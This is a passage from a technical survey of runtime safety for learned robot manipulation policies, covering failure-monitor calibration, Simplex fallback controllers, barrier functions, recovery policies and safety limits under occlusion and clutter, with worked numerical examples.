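The guarantee on false alarms can fail when the scene changes. Xu and colleagues calibrated FAIL-Detect with a flat towel, then crumpled the towel and placed a blue spatula beside it. In another test, they replaced the white and grey towels from training with a green one. The robot still succeeded in more than half of the runs in each changed scene. With the original thresholds, however, most scores became less accurate and in some cases flagged almost every run. Raising the camera by 10 centimetres in simulation did not cause this problem.

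Recalibrating in the new scene helped, but it requires successful runs there. For the crumpled towel, the width of the band came from 13 runs, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 7%. SAFE has a more basic gap, because its developers calibrate it on familiar tasks but intend it for new ones, which the theorem does not cover.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) prepares the monitor for changes by rerunning the policy with distracting objects in the scene and reworded instructions, then including these runs in SAFE's training and calibration. It tests the monitor under stronger changes, such as new objects, different lighting and different starting positions.

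Rajaprakash and colleagues measure performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct. For π0 on a real arm, SAFECAST raised the score from 0.41 to 0.54. But more than half of these runs failed, so a monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73. For π0-FAST, a related policy, SAFECAST scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for constant alarms. The paper states that the method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

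The calibration data for π0 on the real arm included 49 failures. Under the rule above, that would be enough to limit missed failures to 2%, provided new failures came from the same mixture of scenes. The false-alarm rate might be very high, though.

Retraining the policy also invalidates the calibration. SAFE and Hide-and-Seek read the policy's activations, whose meaning can change with its weights, so each new version needs new runs and probably a newly trained monitor. ReAP's detector uses a separate image network that retraining doesn't change, but the retrained policy may move differently and visit different states, in which case the old threshold has no guarantee.

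A safety filter can have a similar effect. When AEGIS lifts the gripper to an unfamiliar height to avoid an obstacle, an observation-based monitor could treat this as a sign of failure. The filter also moves the arm away from the policy's planned path, so successive chunks may be inconsistent even when the robot is safe. Developers therefore have to collect calibration runs with the filter on, and repeat them if they change its settings.

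When an operator responds to alarms, the bound on false alarms still holds up to the first alarm, because until then the run is the same as it would have been without the monitor. Once the operator has moved the arm and handed control back, the policy continues from a state it might never have reached alone. The original calibration doesn't cover the rest of the run unless it included similar interventions.

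### Failed tasks and hazards

All these tests label a run by whether the robot completed its task, not by whether it acted safely. A run in which the robot brushes the person's hand but still delivers the mug counts as a success, and leaving a towel unfolded counts as a failure even though it endangers no one.

This labelling affects the threshold. If the calibration set includes runs in which the robot spilled some coffee but still delivered the mug, the band is wide enough to avoid alarms on most runs of that kind. In a milder case, Xu and colleagues noticed that successful runs in their changed scenes were often slow or jerky, and they suggest that such runs should perhaps count as failures.

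To support a safety claim, the developer would have to label each hazard separately, including contact with a person, spills and broken objects, and remove hazardous runs from the successful calibration set. A spill monitor would then need its own set of runs labeled as spills, rather than as unfinished tasks, to bound how many spills it misses.

### Alarms that come in time

An alarm helps only if the robot or an operator still has time to prevent the harm. These papers usually report detection time from the start of the run, which does not show how much warning the alarm gave. If a glass topples five seconds into a 20-second run, an alarm 30% of the way through comes at six seconds, one second too late.

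Several published examples are late in this sense. FAIL-Detect raised one alarm when a nut slipped from the gripper and another when two arms dropped a hammer. Such an alarm can stop the robot from continuing with an empty gripper, but it cannot prevent a dropped cup of hot coffee from burning someone's hand. Park and colleagues report alarms close to the moment when the failure begins, which may leave time to correct a poor grasp but not to prevent a fast collision.

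Computing time adds to the delay. A vision-language model that Park and colleagues used for comparison took 2.3 seconds per judgement, long enough for a gripper moving at half a metre per second to travel more than a metre. At the same speed, the gripper would travel 11 centimetres in the 225 milliseconds that FIPER took in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, and half a centimetre in the 10 milliseconds that ReAP's image detector took. After any alarm, the arm still needs time and distance to stop.

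ReAP's predictor can rate a chunk before the robot starts it, so the robot could refuse the chunk. In the tests on the real arm, however, the alarms did not change what the robot did, so the results do not show how many failures responding to them would have prevented.

A developer can account for the deadline when calibrating for missed failures by measuring the largest deviation in each recorded failure only up to the last moment when a response could still have prevented the harm. Any later alarm then counts as a miss.

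## Fallback and recovery controllers

A timely alarm prevents harm only if the robot then responds safely. A fallback controller takes over to keep the system safe, often by stopping the arm. Recovery is harder because the policy must return the robot to a state from which it can continue the task.

### The Simplex architecture

The usual design, called Simplex, pairs an unverified high-performance controller, here the learned policy, with a simpler, verified one. The learned policy normally runs the robot, and a switch transfers control to the verified controller when the robot nears the limit of what that controller can handle. *GURU* (2026) credits the idea to a 2001 paper by Sha and cites later uses in flight control and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex as a complement to testing and verification, because neither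 can guarantee that a learned system will behave only in ways its designers anticipated.

The safety argument depends on the switch and the fallback, so in principle developers can retrain the policy without repeating the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this separation between policy and safety argument the architecture's promise, but warns that a common way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for it. The separation is lost, for instance, if the switch relies on a monitor calibrated on the policy's own runs, because retraining invalidates the calibration.

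Assume for now that the switch and the fallback receive the true state, because missing sensing weakens every step of the argument. Let $S$ be the safe set and $\phi(\tau, x)$ the state after the fallback has run for $\tau$ seconds from state $x$. The developer has to prove three things:

1. There is a terminal set $B$ inside $S$ that the robot never leaves under the fallback. For the mug, $B$ could contain the states in which the arm is at rest, clear of everything else, and holding the mug upright.
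2. When the switch happens, the fallback can still reach that set safely. For some time $T$, the state $\phi(\tau, x)$ stays in $S$ until $T$, and $\phi(T, x)$ is in $B$.
3. The switch works whenever it is needed, even if the policy's software has crashed or is sending nonsense.

The third proof concerns computers and wiring as well as control theory. If the policy and the fallback share a program, one fault can disable both. *GURU* reports that the main concern of this kind in nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *PIER* (2026) describes software that tests visual evidence before a robot acts, and states that these tests are no substitute for runtime assurance, because the software has no verified backup controller.

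### Simulating the fallback at every step

A backup barrier function tests the second condition by simulating the fallback. Let $h$ be non-negative on the safe set and $b$ non-negative on the terminal set. The backup barrier is the smallest margin in the simulated run:

$$h_B(x) = \min\Big\{ \min_{0 \le \tau \le T} h(\phi(\tau, x)),\; b(\phi(T, x)) \Big\}.$$

If $h_B(x) \ge 0$, the fallback can keep the robot safe starting from $x$. After the robot follows the fallback for a moment, the new simulated run consists of the rest of the old one plus a short stretch inside the terminal set, which is safe by the first proof. Therefore $h_B$ stays non-negative, so the states with $h_B \ge 0$ form an invariant set under the fallback.

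The simplest filter follows the same rule as verified braking for arms, but it simulates the policy's next command and the fallback run after it instead of enclosing the motion. A smoother filter puts $h_B$ into a quadratic program, with a constraint for each sampled moment of the run:

$$\nabla h(\phi(\tau,x))^\top \, \frac{\partial \phi(\tau,x)}{\partial x}\, \dot x \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(\phi(\tau,x)).$$

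The matrix $\partial\phi/\partial x$ describes how a small change in the state now would change the simulated state $\tau$ seconds later. The terminal set adds one constraint of the same form. Both filters can test only a finite number of moments, so the proof needs a margin for the time between those moments.

Simulating one run takes far less computation than calculating a safety value on a grid, but the result depends on the fallback. With the gripper 8 centimetres from a motionless hand and approaching at 0.5 metres per second, hard braking makes $h_B$ equal to the safety value calculated earlier, 3 centimetres. If the fallback brakes at 1 metre per second squared to protect the coffee, the gripper needs 12.5 centimetres to stop and $h_B$ is −4.5 centimetres. The gentler fallback would tilt the surface of the coffee by about 6 degrees instead of 14, but it would have to start braking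 earlier.

A developer can give the robot both a gentle and a hard braking fallback and require only that one of them passes the safety check. The robot then brakes gently when it has room and hard when it does not. The proof still holds because it applies to each fallback separately.

The simulation also has to match the real scene, and no exact simulator exists for a real kitchen. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), a related filter that looks ahead with an exact simulator raised safety by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in eight combinations of policy and benchmark, but it also made as many as seven episodes unsafe in each combination.

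### The time budget

The switch has to act while the fallback still has room to work. If $t_d$ is the longest delay between the appearance of a danger and the start of braking, the gripper avoids a motionless hand when

$$d \ge v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The policy that Agarwal tested outputs a chunk of ten actions per call, which the robot executes at 20 actions per second. If a monitor checks once per chunk, a danger that appears just after a check goes unnoticed for half a second. A gripper moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 25 centimetres in that time and another 5 while braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. A monitor that compares successive chunks must also wait for the policy to compute the next one. This took 177 milliseconds on the laptop processor that Agarwal used, during which the gripper would travel another 9 centimetres if the arm kept moving.

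The table gives, for each delay, the gripper's stopping distance at 0.5 metres per second and the highest speed at which it could stop within the 20 centimetres between the mug and the hand.

| When the check runs | Delay | Travel before the alarm | Total with braking | Highest speed for 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once per chunk, after the next policy call | 677 ms | 34 cm | 39 cm | 0.27 m/s |
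| Once per chunk | 500 ms | 25 cm | 30 cm | 0.35 m/s |
| Before every command | 50 ms | 2.5 cm | 7.5 cm | 0.88 m/s |

These figures exclude the check's computing time, which can be small. Agarwal's barrier filter took at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of steps on the same laptop, so a switch that checks every command is practical. A learned monitor that runs once per chunk is better suited to problems that develop more slowly, such as a robot that keeps missing the mug.

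If the hand can move at 2 metres per second, it covers 1.4 metres during the half-second delay and the 0.2 seconds of braking. Checking every command reduces that distance to half a metre.

### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping is a good fallback for a fixed arm moving through free space. Brakes can hold the joints still without power or computation, so the arm stays in the terminal set even if every computer fails. This works as long as the arm is not pressing on anyone and whatever it holds is harmless at rest. Several ordinary tasks violate one of these conditions.

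If the gripper has caught a person's finger against the mug, stopping the arm and holding the gripper's position keeps the finger trapped under much the same force. That state is outside the safe set, so it cannot belong to a terminal set. The fallback has to open the gripper or back away, although opening it over a table edge could drop the mug on someone's foot.

If a robot stops while holding a hot pan over a person, the person is unharmed as long as the grip holds, but the terminal set has to be safe indefinitely. Some grippers open when they lose power, and an oily handle could slip even from a gripper that stays closed. A better fallback carries the pan to a clear surface and puts it down. That requires a path, a free surface and controlled contact, so the fallback is itself a manipulation task that someone has to verify.

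If a robot arm stops while pouring, the liquid keeps flowing. Suppose a kettle is pouring 50 millilitres per second into a cup that has room for 100 more when the arm stops. The cup will overflow in two seconds, so the fallback must turn the kettle upright before then without swinging it into anyone nearby.

The right fallback depends on what the gripper is holding and touching. A developer could verify a separate fallback for each phase of a task, but the switch would need reliable information about the current phase from a source other than the learned policy.

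### The fail-passive gap

Cutting the power does not make some robots safe, even when they hold nothing. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies a walking humanoid, which falls when it loses power. Conventional machinery is fail-passive, meaning it becomes safe when it loses power. A humanoid's safe state is standing in balance, which requires power, working computers and a working balancing policy. The paper calls this difference the fail-passive gap.

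Ding and colleagues tested a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved small cubes in a partly enclosed area of 3 by 1.5 metres. When someone crosses a light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a wireless message to the robot, whose walking policy then brings it to a standing halt. Existing methods can assess the detection and decision equipment but not how the policy halts the robot, because nobody has established how often the balancing policy fails dangerously. They compare this with a conventional emergency stop, in which two switches cut the power, with about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours.

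The team interrupted communication in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand in all 12 trials, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is weak evidence of reliability, because 12 successes in 12 trials show only that the failure rate is below about 22%, with 95% confidence. The team has yet to test what happens when a person enters the area while the robot walks or handles a cube.

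A humanoid robot can fall if it stops suddenly, so a harder stop is not always safer. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step first. Using the measured wireless delay, Ding and colleagues estimate a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds, including up to one second for the physical stop. With the longest delay the system permits, 192 milliseconds, the total is almost 1.3 seconds, in which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about two metres.

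Ding and colleagues treat fixed industrial arms as fail-passive. That is reasonable for the arm alone, but an arm pouring from a kettle needs a working controller to reach a safe state. A certifier would therefore have to assess the controller that turns the kettle upright, and could not accept cutting the power instead.

### Learned recovery policies

When engineers cannot write a suitable fallback by hand, they can train one. Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses one policy for the task and another for recovery. A safety critic, a network first trained on recorded violations, estimates the risk of the task policy's next action $a$ in state $x$:

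$$Q_{\text{risk}}(x,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k c_{t+k}\Big].$$

Here $c$ is 1 at the step where a violation occurs and 0 otherwise, and a violation ends the sum. The recovery policy acts when the estimate exceeds a threshold.

The discount factor $\gamma$ and the threshold together determine how early the switch happens. If $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the threshold is 0.65, a violation that is certain to occur nine steps ahead has a risk of 0.63, so the task policy keeps control. At ten commands per second, the robot would then have at most 0.8 seconds to recover. The second Simplex proof requires showing that this is long enough, which the training does not do.

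*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) adds an estimate of how well the critic's training data support its prediction. The recovery policy takes over when the predicted risk is high or too little data supports the prediction. It learns from 150 to 200 demonstrations per task, in which a person steers the arm away from a near-failure. In the tests, a simulated arm had to pull a block from a stack or place a nut on a peg, and a real arm had to plug in a USB connector.

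The table gives the average number of unsafe events in a training run. Both recovery methods used the same recovery policy. The last two columns show the share of unsafe runs that SEVI's critic detected.

| Task | No recovery policy | Switching on risk alone | SEVI | Detected, familiar scenes | Detected, changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 270 | 220 | 154 | 92% | 73% |
| Nut | 450 | 358 | 310 | 66% | 48% |
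| USB connector | 56 | 35 | 15 | 82% | 57% |

SEVI prevented many unsafe events, but the real arm still had about five per hour over its three-hour training sessions. These counts combine mistakes by the switch with failures of the recovery policy, so they do not show what share of recoveries succeeded. The detection rates suggest that the switch is a serious weakness, because a recovery policy cannot help when the critic misses a danger. Control can also pass back and forth near a failure. Shithil and Liu state that SEVI gives no formal guarantee.

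*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) reports how often recovery fails, though for simulated walking and running robots instead of arms. A recovery controller takes over whenever the robot strays too far from its normal standing pose. Training updates the main policy using only the steps it controlled, which avoids crediting it for the recovery controller's actions. Falls dropped by factors of 255, 43 and 21 on three robots compared with ordinary training.

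On the four-legged Ant, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. If each recovery on Ant failed independently at that rate, the chance of at least one fall in eight recoveries would be about 52%. The reliability of a recovery method can therefore vary greatly between robots, so a certifier would need the failure rate for the specific arm and task.

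Some methods have no separate recovery controller. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) uses the same VLA policy, with its weights unchanged, to produce the recovery actions. This avoids extra training, but an error in the policy can affect both the original action and its correction. *ActFovea* (2026) corrects the policy's observations after a disturbance and checks the resulting action chunk before accepting it. It raised task success, which does not measure safety, by 7.0 percentage points when the robot's actions drifted and by 9.8 when camera images arrived late.

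### Staying safe and finishing the task

A robot that stops permanently can be safe without completing its task. Policy wrappers instead provide a formal guarantee that the robot reaches its goal, but not that its route is safe.

Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2025), in *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees*, propose CALF-Wrapper, which chooses at every step between a learned policy and a fallback that is known to reach the goal. The choice depends on the policy's critic, a network whose output $\hat v(x)$ estimates future reward from state $x$. The wrapper stores a reference value $v^\dagger$, which starts at the critic's first estimate, and lets the policy act if

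$$\hat v(x_t) \ge v^\dagger + \nu,$$

where $\nu$ is a small positive number. It then raises $v^\dagger$ to the new estimate. Otherwise the fallback acts, except that the policy still gets the step with probability $p\lambda^t$, which shrinks towards zero.

The proof relies on a limit to how many times the policy can act. If the estimate starts at −100 and can never exceed 0, and $\nu$ is 1, the first rule can apply at most 100 times. With $p = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.99$, the second rule applies at most $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$ times on average. After some finite time, only the fallback acts. If the fallback reaches the goal with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ from every state, so does the combination. The critic does not have to be accurate, because the proof only requires its estimates to have an upper limit.

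The condition "from every state" is difficult to meet in manipulation. A controller may be able to return an arm to a chosen pose from anywhere, but none can deliver a mug that the policy has already broken. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) tests a newer version in four simulated control environments and states that it neither detects nor prevents constraint violations, so an arm could knock over a glass on its way and still satisfy the theorem.

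A barrier filter added after the wrapper changes some of the fallback's commands, but the proof of reaching the goal covers only the original commands. To have both guarantees, the developer would have to show that the filtered fallback still reaches the goal while staying in the safe set.

On scenes with stationary hazards, Agarwal's multi-link filter raised the share of episodes that were safe but unfinished from 1.50% to 21.94%. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses the same problem for vehicles by checking whether, after a command, the vehicle could still reach its checkpoints and complete the mission within its remaining budget. A similar check for an arm could reject a movement that is safe now but would leave the mug out of reach.

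### Failures at the handover

A filter can fail because it has no fallback. Agarwal's filter, for example, executes the policy's original action when its quadratic program has no solution. This can happen when a hazard is close to several parts of the arm, so the filter may stop protecting the robot when it is most needed.

A single unfiltered command can cause a collision. Suppose the gripper is 6 centimetres from a hand, moving towards it at 0.5 metres per second, and needs 5 centimetres to stop. If it executes the unfiltered command for 50 milliseconds, it will be 3.5 centimetres away and unable to stop in time. A safer design would store the last fallback that passed its test and execute that when the program has no solution.

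The policy may also fail after a successful intervention. Its current action chunk is based on a path that the robot has left, and Agarwal notes that the policy cannot observe the filter's corrections until its next call. Even then, the robot may be in a state unfamiliar to the policy, such as with the gripper at an unusual height, as Hu and colleagues saw with AEGIS.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, try to prevent this by collecting more varied demonstrations. The demonstrators also approach the target along curved paths or from the left and right, rather than repeating one path. If the hazards are known in advance, they can place obstacles in the way and demonstrate several ways around them. In tests on a real arm with two VLA policies, the safe completion rate with the filter was up to 90%, compared with 0% for the original policies. Varied demonstrations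 also worked better than the same number of ordinary ones.

Their theorem concerns the states in the training data. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of states in ordinary demonstrations, $p_\nu$ the distribution in varied ones, and $p_S$ the distribution that the robot visits with the filter on. If a fraction $\beta$ of the demonstrations are varied, then

$$D(p_{\text{mix}}, p_S) \le (1-\beta)\,D(p_0, p_S) + \beta\, D(p_\nu, p_S),$$

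where $D$ is the total difference between two distributions, from 0 to 2. If the ordinary demonstrations are at a distance of 1.6 and the varied ones at 1.0, an equal mixture is at most 1.3 away. Training data closer to the filtered states should help, but the theorem does not bound the policy's errors there. Huang and colleagues also point out that $p_S$ is unavailable when demonstrators collect the data, because it depends on the policy, the filter and the scene. The developer therefore has to test the finished combination.

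Another way to keep the policy in familiar states is to brake the arm along its planned path. Once the obstacle has moved, the policy can continue from a state on that path. If the obstacle stays in the way, however, the arm never gets past it.

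## How hidden objects and clutter limit the guarantees

The safety argument for a fallback controller assumed that the switch and the fallback receive the true state. In a crowded scene, they receive only what the sensors can measure, and the right response may depend on something hidden.

Suppose a robot arm has reached into a kitchen shelf, and its forearm blocks the camera's view of the space behind it. A jar may be leaning on the forearm, and withdrawing the arm would make the jar fall. Or a person reaching in from the side may have a hand pinned between the forearm and the shelf wall, and halting the arm would keep the hand trapped. The camera image and joint angles are the same in both cases, so an arm without force sensors has no way to distinguish them.

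### One action for every possible state

Let $X(o)$ be the set of states consistent with everything the sensors have measured so far, and let $U_{\text{safe}}(x)$ be the actions after which the robot can still stay safe from state $x$. A controller that receives only the observations can guarantee safety only if these sets of actions have at least one member in common:

$$\bigcap_{x \in X(o)} U_{\text{safe}}(x) \ne \varnothing.$$

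In the shelf example, halting is safe only in the jar case, withdrawing is safe only in the hand case, and pushing further in is safe in neither. No action is safe in both cases, so no controller can guarantee safety here, however much computing power it has.

Sensors often distinguish two states some of the time. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* extends the limit to this case. Suppose that an action is safe and useful in one state but unsafe in another. Let $\bar\alpha$ be the highest permitted probability that the filter allows the action in the unsafe state, and $\beta$ the highest permitted probability that it refuses the action in the safe one. Let $\delta$ measure how well the sensors separate the states, from 0 if their readings have identical distributions to 1 if the readings always differ. The probability of allowing the action can differ between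 the two states by at most $\delta$, so $1-\beta \le \bar\alpha + \delta$, or

$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

If an action is safe in one state and unsafe in another, but both states produce identical readings, a filter that may allow the action only 1% of the time in the unsafe state must also refuse it at least 99% of the time in the safe state. A filter can always meet the limit by refusing every action, but that keeps the robot safe only if the fallback is safe in both states. In the shelf example, neither halting nor withdrawing is safe in both.

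Refusals create another problem in clutter, because a policy that keeps proposing new actions has more chances to get an unsafe one past a faulty filter. In an example from the same paper, a filter wrongly admits each unsafe proposal with a probability of 5%. If its errors are independent, it has a 40% chance of admitting at least one of ten unsafe proposals and a 92% chance of admitting at least one of fifty. The remedy is to bound the probability that at least one admitted action is unsafe. The filter can do this by admitting only actions that are safe in every state within an estimated set. If this check is deterministic, the only statistical risk is that the estimated set misses the true state.

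### A margin for measurement error

When the sensors locate every object to within a known error, a barrier function can include a margin for it. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, start from the common-action condition: one command has to satisfy the barrier condition in every state that the error bound permits. Checking all those states at every step is difficult, so they use a stricter condition at the estimated state $\hat x$:

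$$\dot h(\hat x,u) - \epsilon\,\big(L_1 + L_2\lVert u\rVert\big) \ge -\alpha\, h(\hat x).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error bound, and the constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ describe how quickly the terms of the barrier condition can change with the state. The penalty grows with the size of the command because the robot may misjudge the command's effect as well as the distance.

For a gripper moving straight towards a glass under velocity control, the condition reduces to

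$$v \le \alpha\,(\hat d - \epsilon).$$

With an $\alpha$ of 2 per second and an estimated distance of 100 millimetres from the keep-out margin, an error bound of 18 millimetres lowers the speed limit from 0.2 to 0.164 metres per second. The gripper stops when its estimated distance from the margin is 18 millimetres. In more than one dimension, a large error can leave the direction to the glass unknown, so moving away from one possible position means moving towards another. Lin and colleagues point out that a barrier of this kind may not exist if the error bound is too large.

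Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway. Their theory assumes that the image contains enough information to determine the state uniquely, and that errors come only from the learned interpretation of it. This is reasonable for the angle of a Segway but not for a jar hidden behind a forearm. To apply the method to manipulation, a developer would have to restrict it to objects in full view and handle the hidden space separately.

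Two later papers relax other requirements, but neither makes it possible to measure an unseen object. *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) shows that a filter for a linear system needs to estimate only the quantities in its constraints, with a bound on the error in one direction. An arm avoiding a glass would similarly need to know how near the glass could be, but not how full it is. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) allows barriers based on a simulated fallback to use estimated states, provided the error stays within a known bound.

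### Probabilities instead of worst cases

A robot can also keep a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) represents the belief by thousands of possible states called particles. After each measurement, the software keeps particles that fit the measurement well and drops others. The paper's filter ranks the particles by safety margin, ignores a small fraction with the worst margins, and applies a barrier condition to the rest.

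In one simulated task, a robot could measure only its distance from an antenna, and the accuracy of that measurement varied with the robot's position. A safety filter kept the robot out of the forbidden region in 98% of 100 runs, but the robot reached its goal in 5%, because its position estimate was too uncertain for it to approach. Vahs and colleagues added a controller that first moves the robot to places where measurements are informative. The robot then reached the goal in 95% of runs, with the same safety rate. With this controller but no filter, it stayed out of the forbidden region in 41% of runs.

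The filter's guarantee covers only the interval between two measurements, so the risk accumulates over a task. With a 99% guarantee per interval and five measurements per second, the guarantee for a ten-second task is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. In another task, where a robot had to locate itself by bumping into walls, Vahs and colleagues had to lower the guarantee to 90% per interval because the robot would not otherwise move. Over 50 intervals, the guarantee falls to about 0.5%, although the robot avoided the forbidden region in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on the settings.

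More particles can improve the bound. A 99% guarantee over 50 intervals requires about 99.98% per interval, which takes around 5,000 particles. This is practical, since Vahs and colleagues ran the filter 50 times per second with 8,000 particles on a real platform that floats over a flat floor. The theorem also requires the particles to be independent samples from the correct distribution, which the software only approximates. It further requires that the filter's quadratic program always have a solution and that a new measurement never suddenly make the belief unsafe.

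For the shelf, each particle would have to describe a complete arrangement of hidden objects. If no particle includes a hand, the filter does not protect a hand that is there. Even if 40 of 8,000 particles include a hand, a filter with a 1% allowance can ignore the 79 particles with the worst margins, which may include all 40. A developer would need a separate, much smaller allowance for injury.

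*Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) avoids the accumulation within a run by calibrating on whole runs. Conformal prediction uses the largest estimation error from each calibration run to set one error bound for the next run. The software adds an allowance for error growth between measurements, enlarges the obstacles by the total, and computes a safety value that also works as a barrier function.

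The demonstration used a simulated robot that moved in a plane and measured its position but not its velocity. With 500 calibration runs, the method guarantees a probability of at least 95% that the robot avoids every obstacle for five seconds. Under the same guarantee, an arm could still collide in an average of five out of every 100 such movements.

The method computes the safety value on a grid over four state variables, so grid size becomes a problem again for a seven-joint arm. Calibration also requires the true state. A laboratory could measure the position of every object on a table, but an object that the estimator has never detected has no estimated position, so there is no error to calibrate. The calibration runs must use the same filter, so Jahanshahi and Chen repeat the calibration until the bound stops changing.

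### Obstacles that may emerge from hiding

A filter that reacts only to visible obstacles may react too late when a hidden one appears. *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* (2020) treats a car losing sight of an obstacle as a game in which the unseen obstacle makes the worst possible moves, and computes the states from which the car can still stay safe.

The same reasoning determines how soon an arm must brake after it loses sight of a hand. Suppose the gripper moves at 0.2 metres per second and the arm brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. The hand was 60 centimetres away, with an error of two centimetres, when the forearm hid it from the camera. If the hand can move at 2 metres per second, the gripper needs 18.8 centimetres of separation when it begins to brake. In the worst case the gap closes at 2.2 metres per second, so the arm must begin braking within about 0.19 seconds of losing sight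 of the hand.

*OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses obstacles that the robot has never detected. The software encloses every hidden region in a polygon and expands the polygon at an assumed maximum obstacle speed. At each step, the filter simulates a fallback maneuver, which must stay clear of the expanding regions and end in a verified terminal set. If no obstacle exceeds the assumed speed and the robot still meets these conditions after each new observation, it avoids every hidden obstacle covered by the prediction.

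OcclusionCBF was tested on two simulated wheeled or sliding robots with up to 30 or 50 moving obstacles in an area 30 metres square. The filter ran in less than 5 milliseconds. At the highest densities, 86% and 70% of the 100 runs succeeded, and the others ended in a collision or with no permissible command. No competing method had a higher success rate. Relaxing the terminal condition helped in the denser scenes, but the theorem then no longer applied. The theorem also assumes that the filter enforces its constraints at every moment of the simulated fallback, but the software checks only sampled moments. In tests on real wheeled robots, a robot using an ordinary barrier filter hit an obstacle that came from behind a wall, while one using OcclusionCBF steered away before the obstacle appeared.

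An arm would need this test for every link, and its own movement would keep changing the hidden regions. The definition of safety would also have to change, because a region that expands at 2 metres per second covers a whole table in half a second, and an arm bolted to the table cannot retreat from it. One solution is to require the arm to be stationary before a person can touch it, as Thumm and Althoff do. With braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and a two-centimetre error, an arm passing ten centimetres from a region that could hide a hand could then move at no more than about 0.1 metres per second. This rule protects a person from a moving arm, but it does not release a hand that is already pinned.

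### A fallback that works without the camera

If the vision system fails, a fallback that needs the camera also fails. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) therefore describes a fallback that uses only sensors that remain reliable. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short motion at every step, executes the first command and then plans again.

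They use "recovery policy" for a controller that keeps the robot inside a safe set without using the camera. This report calls it a fallback controller, because it keeps the robot safe but doesn't necessarily return it to its task. Their "recovery set" is a terminal set that the fallback controller keeps invariant using only the trusted sensors. For a delivery drone, this set could be the states in which it has landed in a field and no longer needs to detect obstacles in the air.

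At each step, the software plans one motion for the task and a fallback that leads to the terminal set without the camera. The fallback plan must be safe for every state within the perception error bound. Both plans start with the same command, so if the vision system fails while the robot executes that command, the rest of the fallback plan still applies. In one simulation, a drone lost its vision while landing and flew up to safety. With a controller that planned only the landing, the drone crashed. In another simulation, the drone slowed down before crossing a road until it had a plan for landing on the far side. Both simulations used a monitor that detected vision failures perfectly.

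For an imperfect monitor, Sinha and colleagues calibrate the alarm on recorded runs in which the perception error exceeded its bound. With $K$ such failures, the robot stays safe for the whole run with a probability of at least

$$1 - \delta - \frac{1}{K+1} - D_{\text{shift}},$$

where $\delta$ is the chosen error rate and $D_{\text{shift}}$ measures the difference between the recorded failures and new ones, from 0 to 1. With 99 recorded failures, a $\delta$ of 4% and no shift, the result is 95%. A shift of 0.1 lowers it to 85%, and the developer usually cannot bound the shift from the data alone.

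An arm holding a mug inside a shelf might rely on its joint sensors and gripper-opening sensor. Its terminal set could contain the states in which the arm is at rest outside the shelf, holding the mug upright and touching nothing else. The fallback could retrace the gripper's entry path. The held mug takes up extra space, so the planner has to check that path again after the grasp. Retracing 40 centimetres at 0.2 metres per second takes two seconds. The fallback works if the other objects stay where they were, but a hand could enter the path at any time.

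Halting inside the shelf takes less time, but the terminal set can include that state only if the arm is not pinning anyone. If the arm will withdraw later, it must also have nothing leaning on it. The joint sensors cannot confirm these conditions, so the planner has to establish them while the camera is working. If the forearm would block even a working camera's view of the relevant space, the planner must reject that pose.

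### Narrow gaps and unseen space

Error margins that are harmless in open space can block a task in clutter. A gripper 80 millimetres wide passing through a 120-millimetre gap has 20 millimetres on each side. If the perception error bound is 21 millimetres, any filter that enforces the bound will stop the gripper from passing through, even if the true error is only 2 millimetres. The tracking error and clearance from the earlier example total 18 millimetres, which would leave only 2 millimetres for perception error. If the gripper is 60 millimetres deep and turns by ten degrees, it takes up 89 millimetres of the gap instead of 80.

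The guarantee also weakens as the number of objects grows. If each object's error stays within its bound with a probability of 95%, the probability that all the bounds hold is guaranteed to be at least 90% for two objects, but only at least 50% for ten. A developer can restore the 95% guarantee by scoring each calibration scene by its largest error, as Jahanshahi and Chen do for each run. The resulting bound is usually larger, so it closes more gaps between objects.

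Unseen space is harder to handle because the filter has to treat it as either occupied or free. Suppose a camera 90 centimetres above the table looks at a 30-centimetre-tall cereal box from a horizontal distance of 60 centimetres. The box hides the next 30 centimetres of table behind it. Treating that space as occupied keeps the arm safe but stops it from reaching a mug there. The arm can reach the mug if the filter treats the space as free, but the proof then assumes that no glass or hand is hidden there, so it can't rule out hitting one.

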